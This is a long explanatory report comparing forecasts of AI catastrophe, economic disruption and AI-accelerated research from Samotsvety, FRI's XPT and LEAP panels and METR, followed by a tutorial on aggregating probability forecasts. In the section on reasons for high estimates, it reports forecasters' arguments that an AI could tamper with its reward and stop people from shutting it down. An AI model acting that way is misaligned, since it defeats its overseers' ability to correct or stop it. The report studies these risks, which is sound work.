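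A takeover need not kill anyone, so this isn't directly comparable with the XPT's forecasts of extinction. Samotsvety also answered a more comparable question. Assuming AGI by 2070, defined much as in the XPT's follow-up survey, the group gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. On the same assumption, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but it would have to be far broader to explain the whole difference.

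Samotsvety's membership explains part of the difference. The group found some of its members through social connections, and several already belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave a 14% chance of takeover, and a 23% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Their estimates were noticeably lower than the full group's, but still far above those of the XPT's superforecasters.

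Most of the group had also read at least part of a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power, and they discussed it over several weekly meetings. This may have made them better informed than the typical superforecaster, but it may also have raised their estimates, since the report argues that the risk is serious. The member who published the estimates said he trusted them more than a superforecaster average, though he was judging his own team's work.

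Samotsvety's members can also disagree about other subjects, but usually by less. In a later exercise on large-scale dangers, Samotsvety (2024) asked four forecasters for the chance of a third world war within about ten years, and they answered 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. Four people looking ten years ahead have less room to disagree than eleven looking ahead to 2100. Still, the eleven estimates for AI ranged from 3% to 91.5%, which is so wide that knowing someone has a good forecasting record does little to predict their estimate.

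### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT's forecasts stopped in October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched LEAP in June 2025 to track how opinions change. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Murphy and colleagues surveyed 339 experts, with new questions roughly every month. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many in the public group were especially keen participants in earlier studies, and FRI weights the group's answers to match the US population.

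LEAP experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, whereas Karger described the XPT as a commitment of about 50 hours. A LEAP forecast of catastrophe is therefore a much quicker judgement, made alongside several others. The shorter surveys let FRI collect more recent opinions from a far larger group of AI experts, who don't have to be interested enough in human extinction to spend months discussing it.

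FRI asked about catastrophe in the ninth round, known as Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are the experts', not the superforecasters', although FRI's heading above them attributes the result to "forecasters". The superforecasters' medians, from the XPT, are 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. They are four years older and do not assume any particular rate of progress.

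FRI summarises the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, so in the slow scenario AI would have hardly any time to become dangerous before that date. By 2100, it would have had another 70 years to catch up.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress was slow, AI's share was roughly 30%.

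When LEAP's experts assumed slow AI progress in 2026, their typical forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were close to those of the superforecasters in the 2022 XPT. When they assumed rapid progress, the fastest of FRI's scenarios, their forecasts were close to those of the typical AI expert in the XPT, who had given 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 without assuming a particular rate of progress.

The two panels consist of different people, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that experts have become less worried. A more likely explanation is that the 30 or so AI experts in the XPT, who had volunteered for a long project about existential risk, were more worried than AI experts in general. If so, some of the well-known gap between experts and superforecasters came from which experts took part.

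### Smaller disasters

Experts and superforecasters considered a major AI harm event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, far more likely than a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The superforecasters' low forecasts of catastrophe in the XPT therefore do not reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

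Superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

FRI also asked when the first event would come if there was one by 2050. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by each group's probability of an event by 2050 gives a chance by 2031 of roughly 15% for the experts, which is the figure comparable with the MIT results, and 17.5% for the superforecasters (0.70 × 0.25). The same method gives 31% and 35% by 2035. These are rough calculations, not answers that anyone on the panel gave. They suggest that both groups see a serious AI accident or attack in the next few years as unlikely but entirely possible, with a chance of about one in six.

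### Why medians do not add up

A similar calculation can show what an overall forecast of catastrophe implies about AI progress. Suppose that slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and that w is the probability of rapid progress. The overall risk by 2030 would be

0.08% × (1 − w) + 1% × w

If the overall forecast were 0.3%, the weight w would be (0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 24%. An overall forecast of 2% by 2050 would imply almost the same weight, 25%.

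This is also an illustration, not a survey result. It leaves out the moderate scenario, which many people consider the most likely. With the average economist's weights from FRI's separate survey (14% rapid, 47% moderate, 39% slow), the overall risk by 2030 would be about 0.2% if moderate progress were no more dangerous than slow progress, and about 0.6% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress. The average LEAP expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, which is close to the 24%, but that was a forecast of votes, so the match may well be a coincidence.

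Even with all three scenarios, the sums might not work. One person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other, but the medians of a group do not, because a different person can be in the middle on each question. Here are three imaginary experts who consider only slow and rapid progress:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01% | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |
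| Expert B | 0.08% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Expert C | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 1.40% |
| Median | 0.08% | 1% | 20% | 0.60% |

Each expert's estimates are consistent with one another, but combining the first three medians gives an overall risk of 0.26%, less than half the true median of 0.60%. Working backwards from 0.60% would imply that the group gave rapid progress a 57% chance, when two of the three experts gave it 20%.

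The medians would be consistent with each other if the experts ranked in the same order on every question, so that the person most worried about rapid progress was also the most worried about slow progress and the most confident that progress would be rapid. Real forecasters are unlikely to follow this pattern. The calculations for harm events have the same weakness, because someone who is sure that a disaster will happen by 2050 does not necessarily expect it early.

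Doing the calculation for each person and then taking the median avoids this. FRI did so for AI's share of all catastrophic risk, dividing each respondent's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes.

### Reasons for high and low numbers

Some of the XPT's sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. They argued that existing methods might need a fundamental breakthrough, and that AI enthusiasts had long predicted too much too soon. Others replied that progress had recently been faster than experts expected. Four years later, the sceptics' argument about timing has probably held up less well than their other arguments.

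The sceptics had a stronger case on the difficulty of killing almost everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes do not depend on the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI in conflict with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Armies would also fight back, and AI might help develop vaccines and other defences.

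The argument about remote populations is much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe, because killing a tenth of humanity would not require reaching the Sahara. The superforecasters' forecasts are consistent with this distinction: they thought an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 24 times as likely as extinction. The AI experts thought it was less than five times as likely, perhaps because they were more inclined to imagine an AI that would go on to kill everyone.

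Forecasters with high estimates listed several ways AI could kill on that scale, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war and control of supply chains. Some of these would not require a superintelligent machine. One team worried that overconfident armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without properly understanding it. Others thought AI could improve itself until it could invent weapons nobody had considered. They added that a single careless developer might be enough, so safety efforts would have to succeed every time.

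The two sides also disagreed about why an AI would do any of this. Sceptics saw no reason for it to be hostile, and suggested that an AI looking for resources would find far more in space. The other side replied that an AI could harm people without being hostile. An AI trained to maximise a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do its job. If it expected people to shut it down for this, it would have a reason to stop them. It could also kill people as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to protect metal from corrosion.

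Much of the disagreement was about how people would respond to AI. Forecasters with low estimates expected the danger to lead governments to regulate AI and organisations to keep it away from critical systems. Those with high estimates expected organisations to hand control to AI because it would be so much more efficient, and thought that safety research was falling behind.

The same dispute appeared in LEAP four years later. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, a high probability of a major harm event is compatible with a low probability of catastrophe and may even help explain it. The argument depends on the smaller disaster coming first and on governments having time to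 act on it.

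## Forecasts of economic, political and social disruption

Superforecasters expect the main US economic statistics to stay close to their recent trends until 2030, although they think AI is more likely than not to make at least moderate progress by then. Their median forecast for economic growth is 2.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in the five years to 2025. If AI progresses rapidly, their forecast rises to 3.7%.

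### Growth, jobs and wealth

These figures come from a survey on AI's economic effects that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it. They forecast each statistic for 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. On the main questions they also gave a range, with a 10% chance that the result would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above it.

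The researchers contacted people whose answers were inconsistent, such as scenario probabilities that did not add up to 100%, and let them revise. Superforecasters earned $60 an hour and experts $100. The prizes went to the best written explanations, not the most accurate forecasts.

Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 finished the survey. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, and 26 of those did not meet the criteria. Two of the remaining economists came from the list of famous ones, which included every Nobel laureate in the field. The sample also had too many Europeans and junior researchers, so the team reweighted the economists' answers, but the results changed little.

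On average, the groups gave the three scenarios these probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI specialists | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The AI specialists were only slightly more confident of rapid progress than the superforecasters. The groups also gave similar forecasts for the economy. The table below shows their medians for growth, labour force participation and the share of wealth that the richest 10% of households own. The latest figures available to respondents were 2.4% for growth, 62.6% for participation and 71.2% for wealth.

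| | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Annual growth, economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Participation, superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Participation, economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Participation, AI specialists | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
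| Wealth of top 10%, superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth of top 10%, economists | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Wealth of top 10%, AI specialists | 72.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.1% |

(One of the paper's charts and FRI's summary give 59.1% instead of 59.3% for economists' participation forecast with rapid progress.)

The 2030 figures look mild partly because they cover a time before the end of 2030, when the rapid scenario is set. The growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029, and the participation forecast is for the start of 2030. If the economy grew by 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 4.6% a year from 2027 to 2029 to average 3.7%. That would be faster than the 4.06% average of the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973.

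Timing cannot explain the forecasts for 2050, because AI would by then have been at the rapid level for almost 20 years. At 4% growth, the economy would double in about 18 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. This is a large difference, but no group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

The median superforecaster expects 58.2% of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, while the Congressional Budget Office expects about 62%. AI accounts for only a small part of the difference, because superforecasters expect 59.1% even if AI progress is slow.

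Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate around 10 million more jobs by 2050 than slow progress. They calculated this number from economists' median forecasts of the labor force participation rate, and did not ask anyone to forecast it directly. The medians were 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. Multiplying the 4.2-point difference by the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over gives about 11 million, which they rounded down. The same method gives about 12 million for the superforecasters. "Jobs" is a loose description, since the participation rate also counts unemployed people who are looking for work. The estimate is therefore of people who would neither work nor look for work, and a few respondents thought some of them would stop because AI had made them rich enough to retire.

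The median superforecaster expected unemployment of 4.6% in 2030, or 6% with rapid progress. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median superforecaster's high estimate was 8.7%, so they gave Amodei's range less than a 10% chance. Their high estimate with rapid progress was 11%, so they considered his warning realistic but still unlikely in that scenario.

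A minority of superforecasters had far more extreme expectations than the median. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of them thought labour force participation in 2050 would most likely be 35.9% or less, which would mean that most adults had left the labour force. In February 2026, FRI gave a shorter version of the survey to LEAP's panel, and the most pessimistic quarter of the 54 superforecasters who answered this question gave 50% or less. With so few people in each group, a few pessimists can greatly change the lower quartile, but the median barely changed (54.6% in the first survey and 55.8% in LEAP).

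LEAP's panel also expected faster AI progress. Its median superforecaster gave the slow scenario a 26% chance, compared with 40.5% in the main survey, and the rapid scenario 15%, compared with 10%. Opinion may have changed over the winter, or LEAP's members may have been more optimistic about AI to begin with. Their overall growth forecasts were still the same as the main survey's, at 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050.

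### Why the forecasts stay close to the trend

Economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and AI needs power stations, chips and data centres that take years to build. Economists also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to hold back growth. Superforecasters were the only group to give historical growth rates as their main reason.

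Superforecasters also expected a surprisingly limited use of AI. Even assuming rapid progress, they forecast that generative AI would assist with 33% of working hours in 2050, while economists forecast 62%. (A job that AI had taken over completely would not have any hours left to assist, so a low figure need not mean that AI does little work.)

Starting from the historical rate served superforecasters well in geopolitical tournaments, and more than a century of new technology has not pushed US growth far from its trend for long. But forecasters who start there may miss a real break in the trend. The survey may also have encouraged this approach, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it displayed past data prominently and that respondents may have relied on the data too much.

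Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the forecasts into separate sources to test the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in superforecasters' forecasts of growth in 2030. Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 83%, and disagreement between forecasters about growth within the same scenario accounted for 11%.

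This result is less damaging to Cunningham's argument than it seems. In the method that Karger and colleagues used, the variance from disagreement about the scenario is

d² × s²

Here d is the difference in expected growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios, and s is the standard deviation of the probabilities that forecasters give to rapid progress. For the superforecasters, d is about 1.3 percentage points. If s is 8 points, or 0.08, the result is 1.3² × 0.08² = 0.011, which is less than 1% of the total variance of 1.56. Someone who expected rapid progress to raise growth by 20 points would get a result about 240 times as large with the same s.

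The choice of scenario matters little in this survey because most respondents expected it to have little effect on growth. The pace of AI progress matters most to people who expect an economic explosion, and they were rare in the sample. The scenarios also leave room for disagreement about AI itself, since one respondent might imagine AI that only just reached the rapid level and another might imagine AI far beyond it. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would appear in the study as a disagreement about economics. Still, the study is good evidence that agreeing on AI's capabilities would not be enough to make economists and superforecasters agree on its effects.

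### The Technological Richter Scale

Forecasts were less conservative on LEAP's question about the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Each respondent assigns probabilities to the levels that AI might reach by 2040, which give an expected level for that respondent.

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked this in mid-2025 and repeated it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the averages changed as follows:

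| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their views the most, closing about half of their gap with the experts. In 2025, a plurality of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade. By 2026, a plurality (43%) expected it to be a technology of the century, like electricity.

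The same people answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the increase, though it might for the scenario forecasts. But 74% of the panel stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

In 2026, superforecasters gave a 34% chance to Level 8, 23% to Level 9, the level of agriculture, and 8.5% to Level 10. They therefore saw a nearly one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as farming did. This doesn't strictly contradict a forecast of 2.5% growth in 2050, though the two are hard to reconcile. The growth figure is a median, so it doesn't describe the most extreme third of possibilities. Level 8 is also compatible with ordinary growth, since the United States adopted electricity without a lasting surge in growth. And the scale covers effects that barely appear in economic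 statistics, such as changes in politics or family life.

The forecasts probably still conflict to some extent. The median superforecaster in the economic survey gave only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 5% a year in the late 2040s. If AI had become as important as agriculture by 2040, growth would be expected to exceed that rate unless there had been a serious disaster. The surveys had different participants and took place months apart, so there may be no one who held both views. Only the growth forecasts can eventually be shown to be wrong, because the Richter question will never be resolved.

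The same round of LEAP asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). Although superforecasters are known for their low estimates of catastrophe, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

Superforecasters are also more optimistic about AI's social effects. About 70% expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The main worry is that AI will make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships, which roughly half of superforecasters and two-thirds of experts and the public expect.

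### Cybercrime, democracy and restrictions on AI

LEAP's ninth round, in May and June 2026, asked about several more specific harms. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median expert forecasts for the losses from cybercrime that people report to the FBI each year:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

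Rapid progress would make losses in 2031 about 52% higher. Experts expected much of the increase to come from deception, including deepfakes and personalised messages that software can send to huge numbers of targets.

Fraud losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid AI progress. The experts thus expect losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, although they gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion if AI progress is rapid. Losses of $70 billion in 2031 would not prove that AI had caused an upheaval, because fraud could have reached that level on its existing trend.

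The question about democracy used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries' political systems and currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median superforecaster and the median expert both expect roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, however, the median expert gives about a 25% chance of four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more.

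FRI describes the first of these as a one-in-four chance that two of the other eight countries, which include the United States, India and Germany, will slide into authoritarianism. Experts with high estimates argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier. FRI's summary does not give the chance of four or more authoritarian countries with slow AI progress, so it is unclear how much of the 25% comes from AI. The threshold is also demanding, because a democracy that fell only to the index's intermediate category, "hybrid regime", would not count.

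Superforecasters and experts both saw a 50% chance that, by 2030, safety concerns would lead the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU to restrict an AI system's first release to the public. The experts' median was 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

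The US order of 12 June 2026 against two Anthropic models did not resolve the question, because both models were already public. When FRI published the results, it said it was watching news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a government action that might meet the criteria. The June order partly supports both sides. The government showed it was willing to block access to a leading model at short notice, but it acted after the release, as those who expected a later date had said governments tend to do.

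### If AI speeds up AI research

Superforecasters and experts disagreed most in a much smaller study. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with FRI on a pilot survey about AI that automates AI research. Such systems could help build better ones, which could then do research even faster. The survey included ten superforecasters and eight experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

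The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger computers and better methods in a single number. Its growth is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model's performance with the old methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

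Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would be three times the earlier speed. Because growth compounds, if effective compute had grown tenfold each year in the earlier period, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year in the later one.

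The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups were asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concluded that seeing how AI performs on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would be much less informative, since many participants already expected AI to beat people on them by 2027.

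The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. When asked to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions.

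The experts generally thought that such an acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that even AGI could change the physical world so quickly, because of technical barriers and because people would intervene. Similarly, most of the disagreement in the XPT remained even on the assumption that AGI would arrive.

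The pilot is weak evidence for the size of the gap. With only ten superforecasters, one or two different participants could change the median considerably. METR warns that some of its medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and that its eight experts do not represent AI experts in general. In the much larger economic survey, AI specialists and superforecasters gave the same median growth forecast for 2030, with or without rapid progress. The survey covered less extreme outcomes, but its results suggest that METR's eight experts may have been unusually inclined to expect an upheaval.

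## How many forecasts are combined into one number

When individual answers differ by several orders of magnitude, as they did in METR's pilot, the published figure depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 3% and 20%. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% |
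| Median | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.52% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 0.04% |

The highest result is more than 100 times the lowest, although nobody's opinion has changed.

### The formulas

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

In the example, the mean is 23.61% / 5, or 4.7%. The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted by size, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number.

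The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule then multiplies all the odds together and takes the nth root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is O / (1 + O). In the example, O is about 0.0052, which gives 0.52%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log odds) gives the same answer, so statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling. The arithmetic mean is a form of linear pooling.

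Extremising pushes a combined forecast further towards 0% or 100%. It multiplies the log odds by a factor a > 1, which is the same as raising the odds to the power a. With a factor of 1.5, the example's odds of 0.0052 become 0.00038, a probability of 0.04%.

Both kinds of mean can also give some forecasters more weight than others. The weighted arithmetic mean is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to 1. If the person who gave 0.1% had the best track record and received half the weight, with the other four sharing the rest equally, the arithmetic mean would fall to 3.0% and the geometric mean of odds to 0.28%.

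Weights can instead depend on a forecast's age. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) multiplied each forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day that passed, so a two-day-old forecast counted 36% as much as a new one.

### Which rule each source uses

FRI reports medians for most questions in the XPT and LEAP, and its dashboard of AI models' forecasts, AIRO, also uses a median. Murphy and colleagues make an exception for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, where they report averages. Each respondent's answers add up to 100%, and so do the averages, but the medians might not. If three people each gave 80% to a different scenario and 10% to the other two, the median for every scenario would be 10%, for a total of 30%.

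For yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus "Community Prediction" is a median weighted by recency. The site keeps each person's latest forecast, orders the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. Among 100 forecasts, the newest counts about 19 times as much as the 50th.

Under this rule, the result depends on the order in which forecasts arrive. The weighted median of the five forecasts in the example would be 3% if they arrived from lowest to highest and 0.1% if they arrived from highest to lowest. The effect is much smaller in a large crowd whose views do not depend on when they answered. Recency weighting makes sense when news quickly makes old forecasts obsolete, as in an election campaign. It is harder to justify for a question about 2100 that has had no relevant news for months.

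Samotsvety's geometric mean of odds, which leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, would give 0.53% in the example. The MIT study of 24 AI risks reported arithmetic means. A few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median, so the use of means, along with the different definitions of catastrophe, may explain some of the gap between the MIT study's figures and FRI's.

### Why combine forecasts at all

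*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) notes that combining several people's predictions is often more accurate than relying on one person. Some people predict too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's median was clearly more accurate than its typical participant.

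*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, points out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but leaves open how informative such averages are about AI. Averaging does not cancel out mistakes that everyone shares, and the way a question is asked can cause such mistakes. In FRI's test of question formats, changing the format changed the public's median estimate of extinction risk by far more than a hundredfold, and no method of averaging would correct that.

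### The mean against the geometric mean

The arithmetic mean is easiest to justify when a reader has no idea which forecaster to trust. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the average of the two, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives only 3.2%. By the same reasoning, a reader who gives each of the five forecasters a one-in-five chance of being right should put the probability at 4.7%.

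The mean depends heavily on the highest forecast. The person who said 20% contributes 4 of the 4.7 percentage points. If that person raised their forecast to 60%, the mean would rise to 12.7%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise only from 0.52% to 0.74%.

Differences between very small probabilities also barely affect the mean. If the least worried forecaster lowered their forecast from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean would fall by 0.002 percentage points, while the geometric mean of odds would fall by more than half, to 0.21%. An expert with excellent evidence that a catastrophe was practically impossible could therefore hardly change the mean.

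That sensitivity is useful only if forecasters can tell 0.01% from 0.0001%, and there is little evidence that they can. A single forecast of exactly 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other forecasts were. Baron and colleagues found that averaging log odds seemed to work slightly better than averaging probabilities in their data, but cautioned that this might depend on how precise people's extreme answers were.

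Whether linear or logarithmic pooling works better depends partly on how much information the forecasters have in common. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) gives the usual intuition that linear pooling suits people who have much the same information, while logarithmic pooling suits people with independent sources. People who forecast AI disruptions are somewhere in between. Most have seen the same benchmark results and read the same arguments, but an engineer at an AI company and a pandemic specialist also know different things.

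The same paper reports the theoretical result that, without assumptions about how the forecasters' information overlaps, no rule for combining their forecasts can guarantee much better accuracy than choosing one at random. It proposes asking people for other forecasts besides their final probability, which can make the combined answer much more accurate.

### The median

One person can't easily distort a median. The essay *Metaculus and medians* explains that giving each user one vote mostly excludes anyone who submits an absurd number. In the example, the most worried forecaster could raise their forecast from 20% to 99% without changing the median.

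However, a median treats a well-founded warning the same as an absurd one. It gives someone with inside knowledge no more weight than someone who is guessing. A friend of the essay's author complained that Metaculus, unlike a market, doesn't let people stake more on forecasts they are sure about.

With few forecasters, the median can also depend heavily on who is in the middle. If the person who gave 0.5% left the example's panel, the median would rise to 1.55%, halfway between 0.1% and 3%.

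The median and the geometric mean of odds are close in the example because the five forecasts are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They would differ more if the forecasts fell into two distant groups. If three people said 0.1% and two said 20%, the median would be 0.1% and the geometric mean of odds about 0.9%.

### Why extremise?

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why an average forecast might need extremising. One is that random errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 99%, a mistaken forecaster can be at most one point too high but could be 50 points too low, so the average tends to be below 99%. For a rare event, the errors make the average too high. This problem does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of log odds.

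The other reason, which applies to every rule, is that forecasters know they lack some of the available information, so they hold back from extreme answers. If five people each say 60%, all for the same reason, the combined forecast should stay at 60%. But suppose they all started at 50% and each found a different, independent piece of evidence that raised their forecast to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone who had all five pieces would have odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is a probability of 88%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a similar explanation for extremising, based on forecasters using different parts of the available information.

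The base rate matters when combining forecasts of rare events. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that "extreme" should mean far from the base rate rather than far from 50%. In their example, it rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

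Suppose two forecasters in Phoenix start from a 10% chance of rain, and independent evidence leads each of them to say 30%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds of rain by about 3.9, so together they imply a 62% chance. Ordinary extremising by 1.5 would wrongly lower the forecast to 22%.

A simple correction is to measure log odds from the base rate:

new log odds = b + a(L − b)

Here L is the average log odds of the forecasts and b is the log odds of the base rate. The ordinary method assumes a base rate of 50%, which makes b zero. With a factor of 1.5, a base rate of 0.1% would raise the five forecasters' geometric mean from 0.52% to 1.2%, while a base rate of 3% would lower it to 0.21%.

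No one knows the base rate for an AI-caused catastrophe, so it is unclear whether extremising should raise or lower the estimate. The ordinary method always lowers it, because it assumes that people who knew nothing would say 50%. That assumption is hard to defend when the event is the death of a tenth of humanity.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared information weakens the case for extremising. It can even justify moving the combined forecast closer to the base rate than the average forecast is. The XPT's participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams, so there is less reason to extremise their final forecasts than their initial ones.

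*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that one version, which multiplies the average's distance from a baseline by a fixed factor, is a robust way to estimate ordinary quantities, but warns that it can produce impossible probabilities. Moving the example's mean of 4.7% one and a half times as far from 50% would give −18%. Working with log odds avoids this because the result always stays between 0% and 100%.

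### What the tournaments show

The best evidence on these rules comes from geopolitical questions. Baron and colleagues used the first year of the IARPA tournament, in which 1,973 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. For each question, the researchers divided forecasters by how expert they considered themselves. They then looked for the factor that gave the best average Brier score across 80 questions with two possible answers:

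| Forecasters and rule | Score without extremising | Best factor | Score with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

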